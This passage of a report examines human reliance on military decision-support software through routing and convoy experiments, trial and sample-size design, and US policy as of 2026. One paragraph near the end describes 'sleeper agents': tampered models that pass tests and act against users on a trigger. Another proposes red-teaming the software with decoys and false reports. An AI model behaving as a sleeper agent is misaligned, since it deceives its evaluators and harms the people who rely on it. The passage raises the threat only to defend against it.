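### When the plan has several goals

The new orders in the missile experiment also turned a good plan into a bad one, although the missiles and missions stayed the same. Whether a recommendation is good depends partly on what the commander wants. Planners often have to weigh several goals, and software may weigh them differently.

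Macesker and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental Validation of a Multi-objective Planning Decision Support System for Ship Routing*, studied this using routes for naval ships. Their software looks for routes that can't be improved on one goal without doing worse on another. If one route saves six hours and another saves 20 tonnes of fuel, which is better depends on how much fuel an hour is worth.

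Participants gave a lot of weight to some features of the situation that the algorithm accounted for only indirectly, through its costs. The shortcuts they used to choose between routes also depended on the scenario. A captain who rejects the top recommendation may therefore be correcting the software's priorities, in which case it would be wrong to score the rejection as under-reliance. Adding goals makes a task more complex and also makes r harder to define, because the same recommendation can be good for one captain and faulty for another.

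The researchers also compared ways of presenting the routes. A mix of tables and graphs reduced the mental effort of choosing a route, but only if people had enough time. Designers who test a screen only on unhurried users could therefore overestimate how much it helps in a crisis.

### A list of changes that made people miss more of them

Some forms of support make a busy person's job harder. In *Supporting dynamic change detection*, Vallières, Hodgetts and colleagues (2016) put 51 students in charge of a simulated frigate. The students had to sort nearby aircraft by threat, schedule missiles against hostile ones, and notice when a harmless aircraft became dangerous. About half also had a table next to the radar that recorded every change, with the time and the aircraft concerned. Selecting a row circled that aircraft on the map.

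On the busy frigate, the students with the table were worse at detecting changes, reported a higher workload, and were more likely to look straight at a change without noticing it, even though the table should have given them a second chance to see what they had missed. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, where watching for changes was the only task, people had been faster and more accurate with the table than with four other tools.

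When Vallières and colleagues gave people the same simulation but asked them only to watch for changes, the table helped again. So people needed spare attention to benefit from the table. Running several tasks at once had used that attention up, and reading the table took still more.

The table listed only true information and recommended nothing, yet people detected changes less well with it than without it. An air force that restricted software to showing information, replacing recommendations with more displays, could therefore end up with crews who notice less. The experiment did not test a recommendation to engage a particular aircraft, which might have required less reading but would also have been easier to follow by mistake.

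Pilots had a similar problem in an experiment by Chen and Pritchett that Marquez and Cummings also review. The pilots had to plan a new path to land quickly in an emergency, using charts alone, a computer aid, or the aid with a plan already loaded. They did worst with the aid and no plan, even though it gave them no plan to follow blindly. They did best when they adopted the loaded plan, though not significantly better than with charts alone. Some failed to improve a loaded plan that could have been better, and some accepted wrong information from the aid.

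### The cost of checking

In their review of automation bias, Lyell and Coiera argue that the bias depends heavily on how hard it is to verify the software's answer. They found that it occurs even when people have only one task, if checking the answer is difficult enough. Many researchers had thought it arises mainly when people have several tasks at once. If Lyell and Coiera are right, removing an officer's other tasks will help her check a convoy route but may not be enough for an air plan with hundreds of connected parts.

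When checks take longer, staff can miss more faulty routes even if their trust in the software hasn't changed. Suppose a staff has an hour to review twelve proposed routes, and a full check catches nine in ten faulty routes. If each check takes five minutes, the staff can check all twelve and will catch 90 percent of the faulty routes. If each takes 15 minutes, they can check only four. Unless they can tell which routes look doubtful, they will catch about 30 percent and let through seven times as many faulty routes as before.

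Checking a complex plan can be quick if the plan only has to be good enough, as with the 40-point target in the valley. In the missile task, a planner could confirm that each missile had the right warhead by going down the list once. Staff with little time can check for violations that would kill someone and accept that the plan may not be the best. This would have worked for those missile plans, but it works less well for a strike on a building, where the most important check is whether the people inside match the people described in the file, and nobody can confirm that from the plan.

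Giving people more to read does not necessarily make checking easier either. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, participants looked for a hostile ship with automated help, and some also received the reasoning behind the software's answer. Response times suggested that this group took in the reasoning, but it did not make them more accurate, possibly because reading it competed for the memory they were already using to track many past moves. The reasoning may also have told them little they couldn't see for themselves, since once participants had picked the right ship, they identified its hostile behaviour correctly 93 percent of the time. Picking the right ship was harder, and more detail about how each ship was behaving did not help with that.

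## Whether explanation, training and interface design correct reliance

Explanations, training and better screens can all lead people to reject more faulty recommendations. They can also lead people to reject more good ones, so a rise in f, the chance of a good plan after a faulty recommendation, does not show that a remedy works. Suppose a remedy raises f by a and lowers s, the chance of a good plan after a good recommendation, by b. It improves the average plan only if r, the share of recommendations that are good, satisfies

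r < a / (a + b)

A remedy that raises f by 0.20 and lowers s by 0.10 therefore helps when the software is right 60 percent of the time but does harm when it is right 80 percent. An army could have good reason to adopt such a remedy and then have to drop it once the software improves.

### Reasons for a detour

The US Army Research Laboratory tested the effect of explanations with RoboLeader, a software agent that advises a person in charge of a convoy. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes two experiments, each with 60 people recruited through a Florida university. Participants led three vehicles through a simulated city while watching camera feeds for threats and answering questions from their command. When an icon on the map showed a possible danger ahead, RoboLeader recommended a detour, and the participant either accepted it or kept to the original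 route. Twelve of its 18 recommendations were right, and the other six conflicted with messages from command, such as a report that the danger had passed.

In the first experiment, a third of the participants saw only the recommendation. Another third also saw the reason for it, such as a possible roadside bomb. The rest saw the recommendation, the reason and how many hours ago the report had arrived. Anyone who rejected a wrong detour stayed on the right route, so f and s can be calculated directly from the counts.

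| First experiment (averages) | No reason | Reason | Reason and age of report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong detours accepted, out of 6 | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Good detours rejected, out of 12 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| f | 0.46 | **0.81** | 0.56 |
| s | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Workload, out of 100 | 64.7 | 65.2 | 60.7 |
| Awareness: noticing surroundings | 1.35 | 0.10 | 3.85 |
| Awareness: understanding events | 11.40 | 13.15 | 11.20 |
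| Awareness: predicting what comes next | 1.90 | 3.85 | 6.15 |
| Trust, from 12 to 84 | 58.6 | 54.4 | 61.6 |

Giving the reason cut complacency, measured as the number of wrong detours accepted, by about two-thirds. It caused almost no loss of good detours, since the difference between 0.85 and 1.10 could easily be chance. Even if that difference was real, giving the reason would improve decisions with any software that was right less than about 94 percent of the time.

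Giving the reason probably worked because participants could check it against other information. A participant who reads that the detour avoids a possible bomb may remember that command has just reported the street clear, whereas one who reads only "take the detour" has to work out which of several recent messages might be relevant.

Showing the age of the report as well as the reason undid most of the gain. Wright and colleagues think participants found the age ambiguous because nobody had told them how to use it. A four-hour-old report may be out of date or the best available. This group noticed more of its surroundings than the group that saw only the reason, but the researchers suspect its members did so by neglecting the route. High awareness scores therefore don't guarantee that someone is checking the advice.

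Workload did not differ significantly between the groups. Trust was lowest in the group that made the best decisions, so a designer choosing among the three versions by questionnaire would have picked the one that showed the age of the report.

### More dangers on the map

In the second experiment, another 60 people saw the dangers along the proposed detour as well as those on the original route. The explanations were also longer, listing each danger and whether RoboLeader had given it high, medium or low weight.

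| Second experiment (averages) | No reasons | Reasons | Reasons and age of reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong detours accepted, out of 6 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| Good detours rejected, out of 12 | 3.75 | 3.80 | 3.10 |
| f | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| s | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Workload, out of 100 | 67.0 | 62.8 | 61.5 |

The explanations did not significantly change any of these figures or awareness. People with the fuller map caught most of the wrong detours without an explanation, but they also rejected nearly a third of the good ones. Compared with people in the first experiment who saw no reasons, their f was about 0.38 higher and their s about 0.24 lower. By the rule above, that trade-off is worthwhile only if the software is right less than about 61 percent of the time, but RoboLeader was right 67 percent of the time.

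The comparison between the experiments is rough because the researchers did not randomly assign people to them. But the researchers interpret the results similarly. They think the extra icons gave participants more reasons to reject advice, which made them warier of all of it without making them better at telling good advice from bad.

The longest explanations may also have led people to miss more threats on the camera feeds. People who saw the reasons and the age of each report spotted about 40 threats, compared with about 48 for people who saw only the reasons, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. An army that scored only the route decisions would not have noticed this difference.

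In both experiments, rejecting a wrong detour was enough to put the convoy on the right road. An explanation that raised f by 0.35 here would probably raise it by less in tasks where the planner has to write a replacement for the rejected route.

### Advice about several vehicles

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) tested explanation on a task closer to choosing a course of action. Participants directed several unmanned vehicles, and for each mission the software offered a preferred plan and a backup. The preferred plan was wrong in three missions out of eight, because of outside information such as the commander's intent. People chose better plans when the software also showed its reasoning, and better still when it added predicted outcomes. Their workload and response times did not increase.

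Later research on similar missions has had more mixed results. In an experiment reported in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021), participants picked a vehicle for each mission and could check the software's advice with a calculator for a small penalty. Fuller explanations made participants check less but did not make their decisions more accurate. Participants checked more, and rejected more of the wrong advice, when more money was at stake.

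Psychologists at the University of Western Australia have found that fuller explanations usually help people accept good advice and reject bad advice more accurately, but can also make them more inclined to agree with the software whether it is right or wrong. Bhaskara, who reviewed earlier experiments for Australia's defence science agency, noted that the most detailed explanations did not always give the best results.

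### When an explanation only persuades

Critics of explanation worry about this inclination to agree. If an explanation merely persuades, people accept more advice, whether right or wrong, so s rises and f falls. This pattern appeared in both experiments when the age of the report was added to RoboLeader's reasons. In the first, f fell from 0.81 to 0.56 and s rose from 0.91 to 0.94. In the second, f fell from 0.85 to 0.75 and s rose from 0.68 to 0.74. Only the drop in the first experiment was statistically significant, so the pattern is suggestive at best. The published results of *Black Box Warfare* don't show whether explanation had the same effect there.

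Whether an explanation corrects reliance depends largely on what else the user knows. In the experiments where explanation helped most, participants had information that the software had ignored or lacked, and they could see from the explanation where to apply it. Without such information, users have nothing to check the explanation against. Suppose the software explains a plan by stating that region D in the valley is worth 11 points because a photograph shows trucks there. A planner who has read a report about inflatable decoys can reject the plan, but one who hasn't will probably become more confident in it.

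This suggests that an explanation should name the few facts the recommendation depends on, and that a headquarters should give the reader a second source for those facts. Without a second source, as with an old database entry for a building that nobody has photographed recently, I expect explanation to do little to improve f.

### Watching the algorithm search

Software can also show how it found a route. Zou and Borst (2025), in *Algorithmic transparency in path planning*, built a tool that draws the branching partial routes an algorithm explores before selecting one. They tested six levels of detail on 40 people with no expertise in path planning. More detail generally improved people's understanding of the algorithm and their confidence in that understanding. But some levels confused them, especially when the algorithm behaved unexpectedly.

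Correct behaviour can look odd. A*, a widely used search method, extends whichever partial route has the lowest estimated total cost, so it may drop a road that seems promising and switch to a route on the other side of the map. A planner who took this for a malfunction might reject a good route, which would lower s. Zou and Borst also found that people may understand algorithms that sample points on the map more easily than ones that work through a fixed network of points. If both methods find equally good routes, an army might reasonably prefer the one that is easier to understand.

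Zou and Borst measured understanding, but better understanding does not always lead to better choices. It might have helped in the valley, where a display of the quick method's steps would show that the method fixed the long-range drone on C-D-E before considering the other drone, which is the choice the planner needs to question. The same display would not help against decoys, because the search itself would be flawless. Recording every step can also slow the algorithm considerably, so Zou and Borst recommend storing only the necessary data during the search and preparing the display afterwards.

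### What training can change

The comparison of West Point cadets with the public cannot show what training contributed, because the two groups differed in too many other ways. In the second RoboLeader experiment, everyone received the same training, but among participants who saw reasons, those whose questionnaire answers suggested little tendency to complacency rejected significantly more wrong detours than the others. Selecting suitable people might therefore raise f as much as training would.

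Assigning the training at random avoids this problem. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (explainable AI), Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) randomly gave 418 people in Britain one of five introductions to software that looks for skin cancer in photographs. One group saw no example predictions. Three others saw confident predictions, unconfident ones or both, and a fifth group also saw that slightly rotating or blurring a photograph could change the software's answer. Everyone then rated 15 predictions.

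Whether the examples showed the software at its most or least confident made no detectable difference. Only the demonstration of its weakness affected how closely people's ratings matched its real performance, and only on some measures. The match also did not improve over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because nobody told participants which predictions were right. Officers who choose strike targets often lack this feedback too.

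Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people happened to see mattered more than the introduction. Which set of cases people saw explained about 6 percent of the variation in their trust, but about 31 percent of the variation in the gap between their trust and the software's performance. Part of the second figure may arise because the software did better on some sets than others, so the gap would vary even if people gave much the same ratings whichever set they saw. The experiment measured trust and not reliance, so it gives no estimate of f or s.

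Letting trainees experience the software's mistakes is more promising than describing them. In 2008, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated industrial process with software that diagnosed faults. Some saw wrong diagnoses during training, while others only heard that they could occur. Those who had seen them checked the software's advice more thoroughly afterwards. More thorough checking is a step towards a higher f, but 24 people are too few to detect a moderate change in how many follow false advice.

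Debiasing exercises are meant to change how people reason in general. Carey Morewedge and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned people to play a computer game or watch a video about biases that affect intelligence analysis, including anchoring and seeking confirming evidence. The games reduced biased answers by about a third immediately and by about a quarter at least two months later. The videos had a smaller effect. These are impressive results for a single session, but the tests were written problems. A planner who has learned not to anchor on a number in a quiz may still stop at a 41-point plan because every small change she tries makes it worse.

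Training people to spot faulty recommendations can also make them reject good ones. An exercise needs plenty of faulty plans to give trainees practice, but if half the plans in training are bad, officers may reject far too many when they reach a headquarters where only three in a hundred are bad. With software that is right 97 percent of the time, a course that raised f by 0.20 would do more harm than good if it lowered s by even one percentage point, assuming that all bad plans are equally harmful. Trainers should therefore score how many good plans people keep, and end the course with a realistic mix of good and bad plans.

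### Planning first, then looking

A designer could make the software withhold its recommended plan until the planner has made her own. She then has a plan to compare with the software's, which makes it harder to accept the recommendation without thinking. Ventura and colleagues reviewed earlier research and report that committing to an answer first reduces over-reliance, even when the software also gives explanations. In one such experiment, published in 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos found that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so busy officers would probably look for ways around them.

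People who answer before seeing the system's advice may defend what they have already decided. The West Point cadets all answered first and rejected about half of the corrections they needed, though it's unclear how much the order contributed to this.

Planning first would also take a staff so long that they would lose most of the speed the software offers. It would be quicker to ask for one part of the plan, which in the valley example could be only where the long-range drone should go. A planner who answered A-B-C would notice at once that the 41-point proposal sends it somewhere else, but one who answered C-D-E, as the quick method does, would find that the proposal matched her answer and take her mistake as confirmed.

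The purpose of showing several plans is to give a sceptical planner an alternative, so that she doesn't have to build one from scratch. This could raise f even if she is no better at spotting faults, as long as the list contains a good plan and she can recognise it. Mercado and colleagues gave all their participants two plans, so their results can't show how much the second one helped.

### Marking the doubtful recommendations

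Software that shows how uncertain its output is could help people decide what to check. The staff with twelve routes to review and time for only four catch about 30 percent of the faulty routes if they choose at random. If the four routes marked as most uncertain included three-quarters of the faulty ones, staff who checked those four would catch about 68 percent. They would also leave most of the good routes alone, so s need not fall.

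Confidence labels did not make decisions more accurate overall when the Western Australian researchers tested them. Their software labelled its advice on vehicles as either somewhat or highly confident. When the label showed less confidence, people rejected more of the wrong advice but also more of the right advice, and they took longer to decide. A label can help people distinguish good advice from bad only if the software's confidence is lower when its advice is more likely to be wrong, and if people can do something useful with the warning, such as checking another source.

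Showing uncertainty does not seem to inflate trust. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) reports two studies in which people trusted software more as it revealed more about itself, but adding uncertainty did not raise their trust further. The greater danger is a faulty recommendation that carries no warning. A program that mistakes decoys for real trucks will show little uncertainty about them, and a staff that has learned to check only plans marked as doubtful will approve the resulting plan without checking it.

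### Cues that recommend nothing

Software can also direct attention without proposing a plan. *Eyes on the Mission* (Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, 2026) tested this with 25 military students who commanded three drones protecting a convoy. An eye tracker followed their gaze across the main map display. When something important changed, such as the loss of a drone, the software showed a message or made part of the screen change colour or blink, but only if the student had not looked at the change within three seconds.

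This restraint may explain why the cues did better than the table of changes that busy students had to read on the simulated frigate. Jei and colleagues also cite an experiment on military scenes in which highlighting only the most relevant details worked better than highlighting every person and vehicle.

Each student did one mission with the cues and one without. The researchers scored the missions mainly on damage to the convoy, but also on speed and on reporting late strikes. Overall, students scored significantly better with the cues, but the gain appeared only among those who did the mission without cues first. Those who had the cues first scored about the same on both missions.

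Jei and colleagues suggest that the cues may work best for people who already know the task. A simpler explanation is that practice and the cues each helped by about the same amount. Students who got the cues second would have gained from both at once. For students who got the cues first, practice would have improved the later mission without cues, cancelling the difference between the two missions. If so, the cues helped both groups, and averaging over the two orders gives a fair estimate of their benefit. Comparing only the first missions of a larger sample would show which explanation is right.

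Oddly, 88 percent of the students said they had not noticed the cues. Jei and colleagues mention research suggesting that people can use information without being aware of it. The students may also have read the messages without realising that only one of the missions included them. The cues did not significantly shorten the time students took to make their first decision after an interruption, so better scores may have come from planning ahead, which some students described in interviews.

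The cues have no s or f of their own, because they contain no recommendation to accept or reject. If they work, they raise h, the unaided baseline. On the invented complex task, raising h from 0.60 to 0.70 would increase the reliability a recommender needs from 50 percent to about 64 percent. Cues could also raise f if they pointed to a change that a recommended plan did not account for.

Jei and colleagues did not test what happens when a cue is wrong or fails to appear. Students who depend on the cues might be slower to notice a lost drone that the software missed, even when the evidence is on the map.

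## What studies would have to show before a system may recommend actions

Frame and colleagues ended their 2022 paper on truck routes by asking later researchers to study when software should be allowed to make recommendations in real operations, as difficulty and complexity vary. Their experiment couldn't answer this because every participant received a plan, none had a deadline and all were novices. The researchers noted that professionals may try harder to do the job well, however accurate they think the software is.

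An army could decide task by task whether a system may recommend actions, for example in routing supply convoys. For each task, it would need the four quantities in the break-even rule: the share of recommendations that are good (r), and the chance of a good final plan after a good recommendation (s), after a faulty one (f) and with no recommendation (h).

### A trial with convoy planners

Participants should be people who plan convoys for a living. Kahn and colleagues want experiments like theirs repeated with non-commissioned officers, members of other branches and people later in their careers, any of whom might respond to advice differently from cadets. Participants should all practise until their scores stop improving, so that the results don't mix the effect of the software with the effect of practice.

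The organisers of a study would randomly assign planners to three groups. The first would have a map and the intelligence reports. The second would also have a display that calculates the time and fuel for any route they draw and shows the date of each report. The third would have the same display plus a recommended plan.

| Part of the study | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| Software running alone on cases with known answers | r |
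| Recommendation group, after sound recommendations | s |
| Recommendation group, after planted faults | f |
| Map-only group | h with no software |
| Display group | h with the software that staff would otherwise use |

The value of h in the break-even rule should come from the display group. The trial can't estimate r, because the organisers decide how many recommendations are faulty.

Each planner would route two, four and eight convoys on similar maps, in shuffled order. A study with only two levels of complexity could miss a benefit that rises and then falls as complexity grows. Deadlines should depend on the task, since ten minutes may be plenty for two convoys but far too little for eight. The organisers could first time unaided planners on each task, then allow twice the typical time in half the trials and half the typical time in the rest. They should also measure how long people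 need just to check a finished plan. If people follow the software more on the larger problems, this would help show whether slow checking is the reason.

The planted faults should resemble mistakes the software makes in practice, such as using an outdated weight limit for a bridge. They should also be rare, perhaps one recommendation in 20, because people who expect faults look harder for them. The planners' files should contain enough evidence to reveal each fault, because otherwise f would mostly measure luck.

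To test for errors of omission, the organisers could withhold a few of the software's usual prompts about closed roads but leave the closures in the message log. If they withhold the same prompts from the display group, which gets no recommendation, comparing the groups would show whether having a recommendation makes people less likely to read the log.

A study should weight bad plans by the harm they do, because a simple count treats a late convoy and a convoy on a mined road as equally bad. Suppose that in 1,000 routes, the display group's plans make 200 convoys late and send 4 onto mined roads, while the recommendation group's plans make 80 late and send 8 onto mined roads. The recommendations cut the number of bad plans by more than half, but if a mined road is more than 30 times as bad as a delay, the recommendations do more harm than good. The commander should decide how much worse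 a mined road is before seeing the results, and the researchers should publish the ratio at which the conclusion changes.

A trial would need nearly 6,000 routes per group to reliably detect a difference between 4 and 8 dangerous routes in 1,000. Organisers can avoid needing so many by planting dangerous faults. If planners miss half of the planted mined routes, and separate tests show that the software proposes a mined route once in 1,000 plans, then about one plan in 2,000 would send a convoy onto a mined road because of the software.

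### How many planners the trial needs

Rare faults make the trial long, because planners must work through many sound recommendations for each faulty one. Three levels of complexity and two deadlines give six combinations. If 96 planners each received one faulty recommendation in every combination, the margin of error for f in each combination would be at most about ten percentage points. If one recommendation in 20 were faulty, each planner would make 120 plans, which would take 20 hours at ten minutes per plan.

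That precision would often be enough. In the invented complex task used earlier, f was 0.25. If the true value could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.35, the minimum share of the time the software must be right to improve accuracy would lie between 42 and 56 percent. The army could then approve software that is right 80 percent of the time and reject software that is right 30 percent of the time, but it couldn't tell whether software that is right half the time would help.

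Comparing two low error rates takes more trials. Suppose the army wants to know whether a tight deadline raises the rate at which planners follow wrong advice from 4 percent to 9 percent, and tests this on two separate groups. The number of wrong-advice trials needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 percent, which means a 5 percent chance of finding a difference when there is none. The 0.84 sets the power at 80 percent, which means an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With rates of 0.04 and 0.09,

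n = 7.84 × (0.0384 + 0.0819) / 0.0025 ≈ 377

so each group needs about 380 trials.

Only trials with wrong advice count towards the 380. In the aircraft experiment, the predicted rates after wrong advice were 8.3 percent for the cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, and about 180 trials per group would be enough to detect that difference. A researcher who instead based the calculation on all the easier rounds, where the shares were 3.9 and 9.0 percent, would plan for about twice as many wrong-advice trials as needed.

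The calculation also assumes that every trial is independent. A planner who follows one faulty recommendation is more likely than others to follow the next, so ten trials with one person tell us less than one trial with each of ten people. Kahn and colleagues allowed for this in their statistical model by grouping each person's answers. When planning a study, researchers can multiply the number of trials by

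1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of faulty recommendations per planner and ρ is the correlation between the same planner's responses. If ρ is 0.2, the requirements are:

| Faulty recommendations per planner | Faulty recommendations per group | Planners per group | Plans per planner, with one fault in 20 | Hours of planning per group, at ten minutes a plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 380 | 380 | 20 | about 1,270 |
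| 4 | 608 | 152 | 80 | about 2,030 |
| 10 | 1,064 | 107 | 200 | about 3,570 |

Giving each planner more faults reduces the number of planners needed but increases the total hours. Even with unlimited faults per planner, each group would need at least 76 people. If the army can find 380 planners for each group, using each for half a day takes the fewest total hours. It also avoids the problem that a planner who has just caught a fault will probably check the next plan more carefully. Studies that use several faults per person should therefore report results for the first fault separately.

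The army could save about three-quarters of the hours by making one recommendation in five faulty. But planners would soon learn to expect faults, so f would probably look better than in a headquarters where faults are rare.

### Three thousand plans without a dangerous fault

The army also has to find out how often the software makes dangerous mistakes. Suppose it wants 95 percent confidence that the software proposes a mined route less than once in 1,000 plans. If the true rate were exactly one in 1,000, the chance of seeing no such fault in n independent plans would be 0.999ⁿ. This chance has to fall below 5 percent:

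n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,994

The software must produce about 3,000 plans without a dangerous fault. If one occurs, the required number rises to about 4,740.

Good software can easily fail this test. If its true fault rate were one in 2,000 plans, half the permitted rate, it would still have about a 78 percent chance of at least one fault in 3,000 plans. An army that wants a good system to pass on its first attempt should plan a larger test that allows a few faults.

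A computer can generate 3,000 plans quickly, but to check them, somebody has to know where the mines are in every case. The cases also need to differ, because 3,000 small variations on one map may all fail to reveal a flaw that would appear on the next map. If the army wants the same assurance for mountain roads as for flat country, it needs 3,000 cases of each.

Measuring how often planners catch dangerous routes can reduce the amount of testing. Suppose the army wants the software to send fewer than one convoy in 1,000 onto a mined road. If planners catch half of the mined routes, the software can meet that goal by recommending mined routes in fewer than one plan in 500. About 1,500 test plans without a dangerous fault would show that it does. If planners catch almost none, the test needs about 3,000 plans.

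Even a large number of trials without a failure cannot rule out a fault that an enemy has hidden. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) warns about "sleeper agents", models that someone has tampered with so that they behave normally in tests but act against their users when a particular trigger appears. Such a model could pass all 3,000 trials, so defending against it means controlling who can change the model and its training data.

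### When nobody knows the right answer

All these calculations assume that someone can tell whether a recommendation was good. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that this assumption limits most research on calibration. Researchers usually measure calibration by varying the software's quality and counting how often people follow its recommendations. This works for "small-world" problems, where the options and possible outcomes are known. In "large-world" problems, people may not know all the options, and their goals may change as they plan.

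The paper gives the example of a hiker at a fork in a foggy trail, with a thunderstorm approaching. Software correctly identifies the left path as shorter and recommends it, but that path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and is hurt. A calibration study would record this as correct reliance on good advice and miss the possibility that the hiker should have waited for the fog to clear, turned back or asked someone with more experience.

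A convoy planner's best response to a recommended route may be to send the supplies by helicopter or wait for engineers to clear the road. A trial that lets planners only accept or change the route would count these responses as failures, or make them impossible. The organisers should let planners delay the convoy, request reconnaissance or question the priority of the delivery, and should score the outcome.

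Scoring a plan on a single simulated journey would also be unfair, because bad luck can spoil a sensible route. The simulation could run each plan 1,000 times with different breakdowns and ambushes and average the harm. This would account for known risks, but not for enemy actions the designers never thought of. Benk and Sokol would judge both how the plan turned out and how people structured the problem and chose a strategy. They admit that this is hard, since most people would find it absurd to call an injured hiker's decision a success.

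Other researchers want studies to use a mathematical framework. Ziyang Guo and colleagues (2024) define reliance using statistical decision theory, which compares people with an ideal decision maker who knows the value of each outcome. Jessica Hullman, Alex Kale and Jason Hartline (2025) found that experiments often fail to specify the decision problem well enough, and they would treat studies without such a framework as mainly descriptive. Benk and Sokol object that this standard would exclude the most interesting decisions. They note that the statistician Leonard Savage thought it "ridiculous" to apply expected-utility theory, the basis of such frameworks, to problems whose possible outcomes nobody can list.

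Hullman and her co-authors are probably right about convoy routes, because the organisers can tell planners how many points a delay or a mined road will cost, so nobody loses points for being more cautious than the scoring assumes. Benk and Sokol have the stronger case on air campaigns, because experienced commanders may disagree about what the campaign should achieve, and if they do, no experiment can produce a single r for the software. An army could still test parts of the plan, such as whether the aircraft have enough fuel, but passing those tests would not justify letting the software recommend the whole campaign.

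### From the laboratory to real convoys

A laboratory can't reproduce the fear of sending friends onto a mined road, or the habits a planner forms after three months of good recommendations. Exercises can come closer to some wartime conditions. The organisers could plant one fault on the first morning and a similar one on the third night, when the staff are exhausted, and compare the results. To test the effect of rank, they could have a colonel praise some of the faulty plans before a captain reviews them. The study should compare these reviews with reviews of similar faulty plans that the colonel hasn't mentioned.

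To test how well the software resists deception, the army could give a team of its own people access to it and ask them to make it recommend bad routes. They might park decoy vehicles or send false reports about a bridge. The team should have several attempts, because a real enemy would learn from failures. Their success rate would show how far r could fall, but it would not estimate r in wartime, since nobody knows how often an enemy would try.

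Before staff use the recommendations, the software could run in the background, planning the same convoys as the staff without showing them its plans. The army could then compare the two sets of plans without putting anyone at risk. This would help estimate r and h under real conditions, but not s or f, because nobody would be responding to the recommendations. A headquarters that plans 20 convoys a day would need 150 days to collect 3,000 cases. If the supplier updates the software every month, no version will reach that number. The army would have to store the old cases and run every new version on them, while adding recent cases so that the supplier can't tune the software to the old ones.

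The next stage could show staff recommendations for convoys in safe areas and record what they do with them. Ranes and colleagues list five behaviours that suit such a record: whether staff follow a recommendation, hand over a job they could do themselves, override the software, or leave it in control even when it makes mistakes, and how long they take to respond. An earlier review by Ranes and others rated such measures the best suited to aviation medicine. Ranes and colleagues left physiological measures out of their experiment because they thought signs of arousal reflect stress more than trust.

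The record should also show whether the planner asked for the recommendation or the software offered it. In the study of army aviators, automation use was more strongly linked to the aviators' own decisions to hand over a task than to their acceptance of prompts. Planners may also use recommendations they request differently from those that appear unprompted.

Records of overridden advice are incomplete, because when a planner rejects the recommended road and the convoy arrives safely by another, nobody learns whether the recommended road was mined. To find out, the army could send engineers to inspect a random sample of rejected roads. It could also hide the recommendation for one convoy in ten, chosen at random, and compare the results. The comparison would give a current estimate of h and show whether planners were losing the ability to work without the software. Hiding recommendations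 at random is reasonable for routine deliveries in a safe area, but would be much harder to justify if lives depended on the route.

Before each wider release, the army should write down which results would make it stop the rollout. Otherwise, a headquarters that has come to depend on the software can always excuse the latest fault. These results could include a single recommendation of a mined route, or a fall in the share of planted faults that staff catch.

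### What the rules require in December 2026

The main American policy in this area is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and last updated in 2023. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but that phrase has never been clearly defined. The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but, according to IAPS, not software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. A system that proposes targets for an officer to approve can therefore fall outside the directive's requirements, even if the officer approves every one.

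The directive's strictest safeguard, a review by senior Pentagon leaders before development begins, applies only to weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* (Toh, 2025) explains that the defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when it waives the directive. IAPS adds that the act provides for a standard framework for assessing AI models, and calls for more testing before that framework is complete.

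IAPS wants the directive to cover decision support too. Its proposals include naming one person as accountable for each engagement that uses AI to choose targets, keeping records that others can audit, and requiring operators to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage. The first two would make mistakes easier to investigate. The review requirement is weaker unless someone also measures how many wrong targets the reviews catch.

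Congress has considered extending the directive. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* summarises a provision on AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about the use of force. The provision would require rules on testing, human involvement, records and rapid retesting. A separate provision would set up a programme for reporting AI incidents. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the first provision would cover systems including those for operational planning and matching weapons to targets. A tool that routes supply convoys might still fall outside it if the Pentagon decided the tool had too little to do with the use of force.

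Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the magazine that this would be a "big change". He said that a traditional planning staff has many experts who check each other's work, whereas it is almost impossible to see how AI reaches a decision. Bill Bender, a retired general, supported oversight but worried that Congress would be slow to loosen restrictions as the software improved. Rules that depend on test results would partly address his concern, because a better system could be used more widely without a new law.

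The Senate committee's June draft went further on testing. It would make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for ensuring that the systems covered by the draft work in realistic conditions against adaptive adversaries, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The systems would have to record the data and logic behind target selection, and the Pentagon would have to track failures and near misses. But the Pentagon's budget request for the year had cut the office's funding by two-thirds, which would make large trials hard to run.

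Neither the House summary nor the Arms Control Association's account of the Senate draft mentions comparing staff who receive recommendations with staff who don't, or planting faults to see who catches them. A high r alone could presumably satisfy a general testing requirement.

On 8 December 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text based on both bills. Its announcement does not list the AI provisions that survived. In June, President Trump directed the armed forces and national security agencies to speed up their use of AI, according to Weaver's *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (2026).

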